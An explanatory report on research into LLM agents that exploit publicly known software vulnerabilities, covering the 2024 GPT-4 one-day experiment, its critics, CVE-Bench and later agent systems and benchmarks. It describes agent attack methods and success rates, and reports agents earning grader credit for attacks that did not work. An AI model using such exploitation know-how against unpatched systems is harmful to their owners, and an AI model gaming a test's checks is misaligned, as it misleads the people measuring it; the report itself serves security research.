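# LLM agents exploiting known one-day vulnerabilities: the experiments and what they imply for mass exploitation

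## What did the 2024 GPT-4 experiment test, and what did it find?

A one-day vulnerability (or n-day) is a publicly known software flaw that remains open on some machines because their owners have not installed the fix. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maker does not yet know about. Turning a public flaw into a working attack has usually taken a person with some skill. In April 2024, four researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested whether a language model could do it alone (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, a set of tools and the public descriptions of 15 flaws. It exploited 13 of them, or 87%. The significance of that result depends a good deal on what the agent knew at the start and how many tries it got.

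### From discovery to patch

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes the usual order of events. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor, which checks the report, then develops and tests a fix. The flaw and its fix are then announced publicly. Attackers can read the announcement on the same day as everyone else, before the people who run the software have installed the fix.

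A disclosed flaw usually gets an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which the MITRE corporation has maintained since 1999. According to NVD, the US government database that adds severity scores to these entries, the finder asks MITRE or another authorised organisation for a number, which that organisation can reserve until the details are ready. Every entry must describe the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code, but the likely impact and the route of attack are optional. A typical entry therefore shows roughly where the flaw is but not how to exploit it. Sometimes a proof of concept (a minimal exploit showing that the flaw is real) is also published, which leaves an attacker much less to do.

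A flaw stays in the catalogue after it is fixed because, as NVD's *CVE FAQs* point out, it still exists in unpatched code. A lot of code is unpatched, and NIST, the US standards agency, gives some reasons in its guide to patch management. An organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch, or first update other software that depends on the patched program. Some manufacturers of safety-critical equipment require customers to update on a delayed schedule, and a customer who patches sooner may void the warranty. If the vendor has dropped support for the product, it will not release a patch.

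According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, Verizon's 2026 breach report put the median time to patch a flaw fully at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use. Many systems would therefore still be vulnerable to an exploit that was ready within a week of disclosure.

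### The fifteen flaws

Fang and colleagues took 14 flaws from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. They used only open-source software, since they had to rebuild each vulnerable system in a sandbox (an isolated test copy) and closed-source vendors tend to patch before they disclose. They also dropped open-source flaws they could not reproduce because the entry was too vague, the software needed unspecified components or the packaged version no longer ran. The paper does not give the number dropped. This filter probably made the test easier, because the agent would work from the descriptions and the filter removed flaws with poor ones.

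Most of the set falls into a few familiar types:

- SQL injection: the attacker slips database commands into an input such as a web form.
- Cross-site scripting (XSS): the attacker plants code in a web page, and it runs in other visitors' browsers.
- Cross-site request forgery (CSRF): a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended.
- Remote code execution (RCE): the attacker gets to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine.

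Some of the flaws combine two of these, so the grouping below goes by the way in.

| Kind of flaw | In the set | Public after GPT-4's cutoff | Exploited within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Remote code execution | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Request forgery | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SQL injection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Escape from a software container | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaked key in a ticketing system | 1 | 1 | 1 |
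| ACIDRain (a timing attack on databases) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 11 | 13 |

The affected programs included WordPress plugins, an accounting package, a Python library for astronomy, and runc, which runs software containers on many servers. Eight of the fifteen vulnerabilities were rated high or critical in severity. Those ratings describe how bad a flaw is in itself, and NVD warns that they do not measure risk. For example, a critical flaw in a program that hardly anyone runs is not much use to an attacker.

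### The agent

Anthropic's Hannah Moran told a developer conference that "Agents are models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). Unlike a chatbot, which can only write about a website, an agent can open the site, read the response, try something and look at the result.

The experiment used a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues developed in *ReAct* (2022) for question answering, text games and simulated shopping. The model keeps a running record of everything it has seen and done. At each step it can write a thought or take an action, such as clicking a button or running a command. A thought has no effect on the outside world, but it is added to the record, as is the outcome of each action, and so shapes what the model does next.

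Fang and colleagues gave their agent five kinds of tools: web browsing functions, a terminal, web search results, file creation and editing, and a code interpreter. The whole program was 91 lines long, including debugging and logging. The agent had no separate planning module and could not launch sub-agents to pursue several ideas at once.

The prompt was long for such a short program, at 1,056 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). It encouraged the agent to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. Outsiders know little else about it, because OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish it and they offered it only on request. Another group's agent had done substantially worse on hacking tasks at about the same time, and Fang and colleagues guessed that the difference was "largely due to the prompt". If they were right, much of the agent's performance depended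 on a part of the system that readers could not see.

### The results

GPT-4's 87% success rate (86.7% before rounding) is a pass@5 score, meaning the agent had five attempts at each flaw and needed to succeed only once. Its success rate per attempt, or pass@1, was 40%, or about 30 successes in 75 runs across the fifteen flaws.

The measure comes from tests of code-writing models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code (2021)* gives the usual way to estimate it. Run a task n times and count the successes, c. Then

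pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k runs, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. Retries can lift a score a long way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the example of a model that succeeds in 50 runs out of 200: its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@10 about 94%. When n and k are both five, as they appear to have been here, the formula simply gives 1 for a flaw with any success and 0 for a flaw with none.

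If all fifteen flaws had been equally hard to exploit, GPT-4's 40% success rate per attempt would have produced a pass@5 of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The actual score was slightly lower, at 87%, because GPT-4 failed every attempt on two of the flaws. It exploited the other thirteen in roughly 46% of attempts.

Pass@5 is the more useful figure for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, at the paper's average of $3.52 a run. If defenders would notice and block the first clumsy attempt, 40% is closer to what an attacker could expect. Nobody was defending the systems in the experiment. The researchers also judged success by hand, and the paper does not define success for each flaw.

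Memory of attacks seen in training is unlikely to explain most of GPT-4's score, because it exploited nine of the 11 flaws (82%) that became public after its knowledge cutoff of 6 November 2023. It also exploited all four of the older flaws, but the difference means little with numbers this small, since a single flaw among the 11 is worth nine percentage points. The agent had web search, and the results leave open what it may have looked up. Within ten days of the paper, Rohlf (2024) rejected its conclusion in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*.

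The other models, GPT-3.5 and eight open models including the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, all scored zero. Fang and colleagues had the impression that these models were much worse than GPT-4 at using tools, but did not measure this. Because marking was all-or-nothing, a zero could mean that a model nearly completed an exploit or that it never opened the right page. These were models from early 2024, and by 2026 Anthropic had reported that its Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working code-execution exploits from a set of 18 Firefox security patches.

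The researchers also tried two established security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, which exploited none of the flaws as well. The comparison with the agent is limited because the tools do not cover several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, so the researchers could not run them on those. The agent also had a written description of each flaw, which a scanner cannot use. The fairer comparison is with GPT-4 working without descriptions, which exploited only one flaw.

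### Two failures and one long success

GPT-4 failed on Iris and Hertzbeat, seemingly for reasons that had little to do with security. Iris, a web platform where incident responders share technical details, relies on JavaScript for navigation, so some forms and buttons become available only after the user has interacted with something else. The agent repeatedly tried to use forms that were not yet available. Hertzbeat's detailed description was in Chinese while the prompt was in English, which Fang and colleagues suggest may have confused the agent. They report no run with a translated description, so this explanation remains a guess.

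The agent had trouble navigating websites even when its attacks succeeded. Runs averaged 24.3 actions overall, and the averages for individual vulnerabilities ranged from 10.6 for the runc flaw to 48.6 for one of the WordPress plugins. One successful attack on that plugin took 100 steps, 70 of them to navigate the site. Some pages exceeded OpenAI's size limit for tool responses, so the agent had to select buttons and forms without reading the whole page.

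ACIDRain best illustrates what a multi-step success involved. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) described a family of attacks on websites that store their data in a database. Such a site may check a balance and then update it in two separate steps. If two requests arrive close enough together, both can pass the check before either has changed the balance. Stamelos's *ACIDRain* lecture slides give the example of an account holding $100, where two simultaneous withdrawals of $99 both go through and leave a balance of minus $98. This hardly ever happens in ordinary use, but an attacker can make the requests collide on purpose.

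Fang and colleagues set up a shop on WooCommerce, a common e-commerce platform, and had the agent attack it this way. The agent had to explore the site, place a test order, note what the checkout page asked for, and then write and run a program to trigger the collision. It needed the browser, the code-writing tools and the terminal, and had to carry what it learned from one to the next. The average run took 32.6 actions. This was impressive for a 91-line agent in early 2024. However, the paper's diagram of the system shows the agent receiving the name of the attack in its instructions, and the attack had been in the academic literature for more than six years before GPT-4's cutoff. The agent did not have to work out that the shop was vulnerable, which is difficult from outside because it depends on how the server handles its database.

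### Taking the descriptions away

The researchers then ran GPT-4 without the CVE descriptions, so it had to find each flaw before it could exploit it. Its pass@5 fell from 87% to 7%, or one flaw out of fifteen.

Part of the trouble was that the agent would fix on one kind of attack. On a site vulnerable to request forgery, it would list several possible attacks, choose one, such as SQL injection, and keep trying variations of it without returning to the list. Yao and colleagues had seen something similar when ReAct was used for question answering, where the model sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. The agent also didn't search longer when it lacked the descriptions. It took 21.3 actions on average without them, three fewer than with them. Fang and colleagues suspected that the limit on how much text GPT-4 could process at once was partly responsible, and they expected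 planning modules and sub-agents to help.

Oddly, the agent identified the right flaw in five of the fifteen cases (33.3%) but exploited only one of those five. The paper does not explain how exact an identification had to be, and a correct guess at the general type of flaw might have been enough. The paper also gives a rate of 55.6% for flaws after the cutoff, which does not match any whole number out of 11. It does match five out of nine, so the researchers may have counted only the nine flaws that the agent could exploit with a description.

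Fang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. That fits the fall from 87% to 7%, but it does not explain why the agent could not exploit four flaws that it did find. With the descriptions, it failed on only two flaws in the whole set, so the descriptions must have supplied more than the type of flaw, perhaps the exact place to look or the right search terms.

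## Does the 87% figure show that the agent could write exploits?

The best-known objection to the GPT-4 result is that the agent could search the web. Rohlf, a security researcher, raised it on 21 April 2024 after finding published exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The NVD entry for each of the 11 linked to its exploit, and in many cases that link was the first Google result. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had combined existing material, like an "intelligent scanner and crawler", and had shown no ability to work out exploits for itself.

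### Copying or reasoning

Most of the flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, but the agent had a search engine and could have found exploits online. Some of the figures Fang and colleagues reported also fit Rohlf's reading. Without the descriptions, the agent had nothing specific to search for, and it exploited only one flaw. The runc flaw, whose public exploit is a single command, took the fewest steps. Neither fact is decisive, because a description also helps with writing an exploit from scratch, and a short exploit takes few steps to write.

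Retrieval cannot explain all of the agent's successes, though. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two successes were on flaws with no public exploit that he could find. One was ACIDRain, which has no CVE number and therefore no NVD entry. A published paper described the technique, but the agent still had to write a program for a particular shop's checkout. The agent also failed on the Hertzbeat flaw, even though its advisory contains a proof of concept, according to Rohlf. He got GPT-4 to explain the Chinese text in detail, which casts doubt on the researchers' guess that a language barrier caused the failure.

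Rohlf ran one small test of whether GPT-4 could write an exploit from a CVE description alone. The model failed because the description leaves out a technical detail that the public exploits include. Rohlf does not name the flaw, but the detail matches the runc vulnerability. The original agent must have got that detail elsewhere, perhaps by copying it from a web page or by trial and error in its terminal.

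Rohlf's objection weakens the claim about GPT-4's reasoning more than the claim about risk, because attackers can search the web too. If an agent can read an advisory, find an exploit, adapt it and run it for a few dollars, the owner of an unpatched website is no safer because the exploit was copied. In a discussion of the critique on the Dailydave security mailing list, one participant argued that what matters is the speed of the exploit relative to the speed of patching. Koshy (2024) answered that this was probably a separate issue.

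An agent that depends on public exploits poses less risk in one way, because it has to wait for someone to publish one, and often nobody does. Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses*, estimated from a sample of GitHub's security advisories for May 2026 that roughly half came without an exploit.

Fang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Rohlf. The Stack, a technology news site, messaged the lead author and got no answer. Three days before the critique appeared, Daniel Kang, one of the four researchers, had said in Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) that the agent "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do". This claim is more modest than the paper's suggestion of an "emergent capability", and Rohlf's findings do little to undermine it.

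### Exploits without a search engine

As a better test, Rohlf proposed giving the model the CVE description and no internet access. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) came close to running this test in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 increasing amounts of information about 100 web flaws, then ran the resulting exploits by hand on local copies of the software. In the first three conditions below, a flaw counted as exploited only if all three attempts worked, a much stricter standard than one success in five attempts.

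| Information given to the model | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and the source files it changed | 21% | 34% |
| Other relevant functions, picked out by hand | 38% | 54% |
| Worked examples, reasoning prompts and feedback as well | 68% | 72% |

A description alone was occasionally enough to write an exploit. In three of the eight cases, the description explained how to exploit the flaw, and in the other five it gave a clear root cause and the code had no further protection. The last two rows are weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because people had to trace the vulnerable path through the code and choose the functions. Still, NVD and Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, accepted 23 of the new exploits, which is hard to explain by copying alone.

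A June 2026 study from Cisco divided the information more finely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, asked 17 models to draft exploits for 68 flaws at six levels:

1. The CVE description.
2. The description and the CVE number.
3. Both of these and the NVD record, which typically has the type of weakness, the affected versions, severity scores and reference links.
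4. The description, the number and GitHub's security advisory, without the NVD record.
5. The description, the number, the NVD record and the advisory.
6. All of this and related material from GitHub, such as code changes and discussions.

All the models did better with more information. The large gain came between levels 2 and 3, with the NVD record, and scores then tended to level off. The models had only the prompt and could not follow the links, so the gain presumably came from the facts in the record. This suggests a position between those of Rohlf and of Fang and colleagues, in which the 2024 agent may have gained a lot from looking things up without copying anyone's exploit.

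The evidence is fairly weak, however, because Chen and colleagues never ran the exploits. GPT-5.2 compared each draft with a human-written exploit and marked it out of 26. Only 10 of those points were for hitting the right target and being reproducible. The rest covered qualities such as safety, clarity and documentation, so a tidy exploit that failed could outscore a messy one that worked. OpenAI's o3 did best on remote code execution at level 5, averaging 17 points, and GPT-4o scored 7. Every test flaw also had a published exploit, which some of the models may have seen in training.

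Oke and colleagues ran their agent's exploits on 25 web applications whose flaws became public after the models' training cutoff. They withheld any public exploits but let the agent read the source code. The agent exploited 10 of the 25 when they told it the type of flaw, the affected component and the intended effect, and four when they told it nothing about the flaw. With those details, it exploited six of the 14 flaws that had public exploits and four of the 11 that had none. These numbers are rough because the agent had only one run per flaw, but it clearly didn't need a public exploit to exist.

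By 2026 researchers had also tested agents on tasks with no existing exploit to copy. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, gave two agents a zero-day flaw in QuickJS, a JavaScript engine. They had to build exploits by reading source code, debugging and trial and error, and they solved most of the challenges in under an hour. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), agents had to work backwards from patches for compiled programs. On a subset of 20 tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent produced no working exploits with reasoning turned off and five with reasoning at maximum, at about 13 times the cost. Extra reasoning should make much less difference to an agent that only fetches exploits.

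Rohlf's 2024 statement that there was "little evidence" that language models could exploit complex or novel flaws was fair at the time but is now out of date. The narrower criticism, that the 87% figure reflects an unknown mix of copying and reasoning, still holds.

### Fifteen hand-picked flaws

Fifteen is a small sample, and a confidence interval gives some idea of how small. The simplest textbook formula breaks down here, putting the upper end of the range for 13 out of 15 at 104%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a success rate p on n flaws, its two ends are

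[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 13 out of 15 the interval runs from about 62% to 96%, and for the nine out of 11 flaws after the cutoff it runs from 52% to 95%. The result therefore fits an agent that can exploit nearly everything of this kind, and also one that fails more than a third of the time. One finding does survive the small sample. Without the descriptions, the interval for one out of 15 is 1% to 30%, well below the range with them, so the descriptions almost certainly made a large difference.

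These intervals are still too narrow, because the formula assumes that the flaws are a random sample from a larger population. Fang and colleagues kept only the flaws they could reproduce, and Rohlf suspected that this was the main reason the paper misleads. This selection favours flaws with clear descriptions or published exploits, which would be easier for an agent to exploit. By Rohlf's count, 73% of the flaws in the set had a public exploit, compared with roughly half of the advisories that Oke and colleagues sampled two years later.

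Zhao and colleagues' selection process shows how much a filter like this can remove. In each round, they picked one flaw at random from each of five types and kept each one if it was in open-source software and they could reproduce it. They needed 35 rounds, or about 175 picks, to collect 100 flaws. The filter kept 31 cross-site scripting flaws but only 12 that involve uploading a malicious file.

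If Fang and colleagues discarded the same share, and their agent would have failed on every flaw they discarded, its success rate on the whole pool would be about 50%, not 87%. The second assumption is pessimistic, since a flaw that academics cannot rebuild may be easy to attack on a live system. But the confidence interval does not account for the discarded flaws, and a larger sample chosen the same way would have the same bias.

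Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Gregory (2024), in an interview for IBM, that 87% "may be an overstatement". Yang said results would depend on whether the target was, say, a web service, a print server or a router, and on how many times the researchers had tried.

Later benchmarks have largely solved the problem of size. In *ExploitGym*, for example, the two strongest models produced working exploits for 157 and 120 vulnerabilities. Selection is harder to fix, because any test that runs exploits can only include vulnerabilities that someone can reproduce.

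### A sandbox with no defenders

Fang and colleagues' sandbox made the agent's job easier because every target was vulnerable and nobody was defending it. A real attacker first has to find systems running the affected version, and some of those will have the patch or a configuration that blocks the attack.

Earlier work by the same group suggests how large the gap may be. *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024) reviews a paper in which the group's GPT-4 agent exploited 11 of 15 vulnerabilities on sandboxed websites. The researchers then tried the agent on about 50 real sites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found one flaw, which exposed no personal data. The comparison is rough, because the agent had no vulnerability descriptions to work from and nobody knows how many of the real sites were vulnerable.

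The lack of defenders may matter less than it seems. In the same review, Rohlf noted that websites log failed attacks, but that a site on the public internet often gets tens of thousands of similar requests within minutes. An agent's failed first attempts could easily go unnoticed among them.

More realistic tests have since produced lower but nonzero scores. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), the best agent found 31 vulnerabilities across 12 web applications with three attempts at each task. The weaker agents solved between 3% and 8% of the tasks, and results varied a lot from run to run. In *ExploitGym*, models still had some success with widely used software defences switched on. It is no longer plausible that agents can only exploit flaws in easy test environments, though the 2024 score came from one.

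### The withheld prompt and transcripts

Fang and colleagues withheld the prompt at OpenAI's request, and they also didn't release their code or any record of what the agent did. They argued that withholding details was normal practice, citing the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. Another reason for caution, which they don't mention, is that four of the flaws had become public only about a month earlier, so many systems were probably still unpatched.

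Rohlf accepted that this was the researchers' decision but thought the danger was imaginary. He argued that attackers probably had similar tools already, so secrecy mostly deprived defenders of information. This is convincing for the flaws with public exploits, since attackers would have learned little from a transcript that they couldn't already find through NVD's links. As the researchers describe it, OpenAI's request covered only the prompt, so it doesn't explain why they couldn't publish a list of the agent's web searches, which would have done much to settle the argument about copying.

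Readers also have to take the scoring on trust, because nobody but Fang and colleagues can check it. Oke and colleagues found that when a simple ReAct agent reported a working exploit on a standard set of test programs, it was right only 19% of the time. Fang and colleagues judged success by hand, so false reports from the agent probably did not inflate their score.

Some later researchers have been more open. Heelan published the code for the QuickJS experiment along with the agents' raw data. *CyberEvolver* (2026) includes an audit of successful runs, some of them on CVE-Bench, a later benchmark of web flaws. The researchers checked whether the agents had inspected the target, built an exploit and adjusted it in response to feedback. They could not rule out that the models had seen public write-ups in training, but they thought simple recall was unlikely to explain the results. A similar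 check of the 2024 transcripts could show how many of the 13 exploits GPT-4 had copied.

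## What did larger and stricter tests find?

The Illinois group next worked on the 2024 agent's main weakness, its poor performance without a description of the vulnerability. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), they replaced the single agent with a team. A supervisor chooses which attack to try and assigns it to an agent that specialises in that type, such as SQL injection or cross-site scripting. The specialist reports back and the supervisor decides what to do next, so the team can drop an attack that isn't working, which the single agent had often failed to do.

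Agents' success rates depend heavily on which vulnerabilities are tested. In a talk called *CVE-Bench*, Kang said that agents given no description of the vulnerability succeeded about 60% of the time on an earlier set and about 10% on a newer one. He blamed the gap on the earlier set being unrepresentative, a complaint much like the one critics had made about the 87% result.

### Forty critical flaws from six weeks

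*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) introduced the newer set. Its team included three of the four researchers behind the GPT-4 experiment. They considered every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications, all rated critical (at least 9 out of 10 for severity). Kang said they fixed the dates to avoid sampling bias. Fixed dates leave less room for hand-picking, but the researchers still dropped any flaw they could not reproduce, as they had in 2024.

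Twelve of the flaws were in content management software, such as WordPress plugins, and seven were in AI or machine-learning applications. Each application ran in its own containers (isolated packages of software), and the researchers wrote a working exploit for each flaw to prove that the task was possible. The set-up and exploit together took them between 5 and 24 hours per flaw.

To succeed, an agent had to achieve any one of eight goals:

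- make the website stop responding
- read files on the server
- create a file on the server
- read a protected database table
- change the database
- log in as the administrator
- give an ordinary user more privileges
- make the server send a request to a forbidden address.

A grading program on the server then checked the results, for example by testing whether the site still responded or whether the database had changed. This is more consistent than the hand-scoring used in 2024, though Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack gets no credit if the program doesn't check for its effect.

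In the zero-day setting, the agent received the address of the site and the list of goals. In the one-day setting, it also received the description of the flaw from NVD. The researchers ran three agent frameworks five times in each setting, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a limit of 30 rounds per task:

- Cy-Agent is a simple loop in the style of ReAct, which another group had developed for hacking puzzles.
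- T-Agent is the team of specialists, with the addition of sqlmap, a standard tool that automates SQL injection.
- AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent that criticises its own reasoning before it plans each step.

Runs were cheap, averaging between $0.60 and $1.70 per task.

### 13% or 25%?

Cy-Agent exploited one of the 40 flaws (2.5%) in the one-day setting with five attempts. The paper is inconsistent about the best one-day result. It is T-Agent's 13% in the introduction, but 25% in the results section and the conclusion, where 13% is the best zero-day result.

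The lower figure, 13%, is probably right. Zhu and colleagues kept "up to 13%" in the abstract published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and their conference slides also give 13%, with no mention of 25%. The zero-day scores also support the lower figure. Kang's figure was about 10%, and Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, also give 10% for both T-Agent and AutoGPT. These numbers would make sense if Zhu and colleagues' final scores were 10% without descriptions and 13% with them, and their results section was left over from an earlier draft.

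A 13% success rate on 40 flaws is five successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 26%. That is well below the interval for the 2024 result, which started at 62%, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

### Why the score fell so far

Cy-Agent did far worse than the 2024 agent, though the two work in roughly the same way, so the basic design doesn't explain much of the gap. The model probably doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o was newer than the GPT-4 of the original experiment. Fang and colleagues had suspected that their prompt made a large difference, and Zhu and colleagues think Cy-Agent suffered because it was designed for puzzles with a clear target. In *CVE-Bench*, an agent has to explore a whole application, and the descriptions are often brief even in the one-day setting.

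The choice of flaws probably matters more. A third of the flaws in the 2024 set were cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, and the agent usually exploited them. Running such code is not one of the eight goals in *CVE-Bench*, so an agent would have to use it to get something else, such as the administrator's account.

The step limit may also have contributed to the fall, because some of the 2024 agent's longer attacks needed more than 30 rounds. All of these things changed at once, so it isn't possible to say how much each one contributed.

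The agents' logs show that they often explored too few of the possible attacks and concentrated too much on login forms. Cy-Agent tended to scan every port (numbered network connection) on the target, although the instructions specified which one the website used. In a successful attack on a billing system, T-Agent's SQL specialist confirmed the flaw with sqlmap, but the supervisor then told it to write an attack without the tool. After 12 failures, the supervisor changed its instructions, and the specialist used sqlmap again to extract the data.

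The sqlmap tool accounts for some of the team's advantage over a single agent. Database reads made up 68% of T-Agent's successes in the zero-day setting and 30% in the one-day setting, compared with none of AutoGPT's. But Cy-Agent also tried sqlmap on most of the flaws, so access to the tool was not enough.

AutoGPT did better without the descriptions than with them. Zhu and colleagues found that it sometimes came across an easier flaw than the one described. On a payroll system, for example, the CVE entry concerned one page, but AutoGPT got in through the login form. Such a result is just as useful to an attacker, but it is less useful as a measure of one-day exploitation, because a success does not always mean that the agent exploited the flaw in the CVE entry.

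### Credit for attacks that failed

In July 2025, an overlapping group of researchers found that the grading program had given agents too much credit. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests of AI agents. It mainly covers whether completing a task requires the skill being tested and whether the grader gives credit only for completed tasks. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven and with the grading in seven. In one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because some requests were impossible and the correct response was to change nothing.

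They also applied the checklist to *CVE-Bench* and found two serious faults. One involved time-based SQL injection, in which the attacker cannot see query results but can make the database pause when a condition is true. By timing many responses, the attacker can work out the data piece by piece. The grader counted an attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log. However, a database can log a command without executing it, so an agent could pass by putting the command somewhere it had no effect. This fault inflated scores by up to 32.5 percentage points.

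The other fault was that the grader checked only whether anything had contacted the forbidden address. The agent was supposed to make the website contact it, but since the agent was on the same network, it could do so itself. The researchers became suspicious when a GPT-4o agent kept succeeding on a task that required it to build a malicious web server, which should have been difficult. After they closed the shortcut, scores fell by up to 10 points.

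These numbers are hard to reconcile with the size of the benchmark. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the pause-command fix affected nine tasks and the network fix affected three. Those are 22.5% and 7.5% of the 40 tasks, so both drops are larger than the fixes alone could produce. Variation between runs might explain the difference. A score of 13%, or even 25%, also can't fall by 32.5 points, so the runs in the audit must have been different from the published ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the 13%, if any, was credit for failed attacks.

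Version 2.0 requires agents to extract actual data from the database, and it accepts requests to the forbidden address only from the website. It also fixes some smaller faults. On two tasks the grader had counted a failed login as a success, and on the payroll system anyone could open the administrator's page without a password.

Grading errors can also make scores too low. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) describes runs in which an agent reported critical findings but the grader crashed, and the benchmark recorded the crash as a failed attack. Bulanek runs a company that sells automated security testing, so he has an interest in higher scores, but his claim is specific and others can check it.

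### From 13% to 90% in a year

By early 2026, two new systems had reached 30% on *CVE-Bench* by different methods. *PenForge* (2026) keeps to the zero-day setting. It surveys the target and then builds specialist agents to suit what it finds, whereas T-Agent's specialists are fixed in advance. PenForge's score was three times the previous best.

AXE is a tool for software maintainers, who receive far more vulnerability reports than they can check. It tries to confirm a report by exploiting the flaw. Sajadi and colleagues gave it the application's source code, the general type of weakness and the location of the suspect lines, but no CVE description or internet access. One agent plans, one reads the code and one carries out the attack. After each round, the planner receives the grader's verdict and can revise its approach.

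Using GPT-4o, AXE exploited 12 of the 40 flaws within five attempts. Without the source code and the other hints, it exploited four. A single agent with all the hints exploited seven, so the hints and dividing the work among agents both helped. The hints were unusually good, though, because the researchers had located each flaw by hand, using patches, advisories and public exploits. A report from an automatic scanner would often be less precise.

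Sajadi and colleagues then examined 25 of AXE's failures, some of which had several causes. In 15, the agent had misunderstood what the flaw allowed, for example through a wrong assumption about who needed to log in. In 11 it attacked the wrong part of the application, and in 11 it skipped a necessary step, such as changing a setting first. Only six involved a badly constructed attack. GPT-4o's main difficulty was working out how the application behaved, which a stronger model would probably do better.

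In February 2026, OpenAI reported that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90% in the zero-day setting, on flaws that were all rated critical. This was higher than the 2024 agent's score with vulnerability descriptions.

| System | Information about the flaw | Score on *CVE-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Cy-Agent (GPT-4o) | Description | 2.5% |
| T-Agent (GPT-4o) | Description | 13% |
| T-Agent and AutoGPT (GPT-4o) | None | 10% each |
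| Single agent in the AXE study (GPT-4o) | Type, location and source code | 17.5% |
| AXE (GPT-4o) | Type, location and source code | 30% |
| *PenForge* | None | 30% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None | 90%, on 34 tasks |

Plotting these scores as a single line would be a mistake. OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks from version 1.0 of the benchmark, which predates the grading fixes. The other systems were given different information about the flaws, and the benchmark has kept changing. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* records another version, from January 2026, that changed one of the attack goals.

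Still, these differences are too small to explain the jump. If GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six of the missing tasks, it would have scored about 77% on the full set. Taking both of the audit's largest reductions off the 90% leaves just under half. This correction is crude, since a different model might gain more or less from the same loopholes, but the result is still several times GPT-4o's score without descriptions. The low scores of 2025 were due more to GPT-4o and the agents built around it than to any lasting limit on language models.

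### Beyond web applications

Web applications are convenient targets because an agent can send a request and usually see what happened. Other software can be harder to attack. *CyberGym* (2025) tests whether agents can write a proof of concept for each of 1,507 flaws, given a description of the flaw and the program's source code. Without extended reasoning, the best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9%. Extended reasoning helped that model only slightly, but it raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 7.7% to 22.0%. Most successes were on simpler tasks that needed short proofs of concept and few steps.

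The agents in *CyberGym* had the source code and still failed on most flaws, so extra information doesn't make up for a hard task. Their 22% success rate can't be compared with AXE's 30%, even though both sets of agents could read the code, because they attacked different kinds of software, used different models, and had to produce different things.

CVE-GENIE, a system of cooperating agents, automates more of the process. It starts from a CVE entry, gathers related material, rebuilds the vulnerable software, and produces an exploit and a way to check it. It succeeded on 51% of 841 CVEs, at an average cost of $2.77 each. With a sample this large, the confidence interval is only about 48% to 54%.

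The design also reduces selection bias, because CVE-GENIE has to rebuild the software itself, and a flaw it cannot reproduce counts as a failure instead of being dropped from the test. The 51% therefore partly measures how well agents can install old software. An attacker does not need that skill when the target is already running, although a private copy is useful for practice.

Other researchers have started from the patch. A patch shows which lines the developers changed, and for open-source software anyone can read it. An attacker can use it to find roughly the kind of location that AXE was given, without anyone marking it by hand, but still has to work out why the old code was unsafe and how to reach it. *Patch-to-PoC*, a 2026 study, tested agents on this problem in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The agents had to produce a proof of concept, which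 may only need to trigger the flaw, while taking control of a machine can require much more work.

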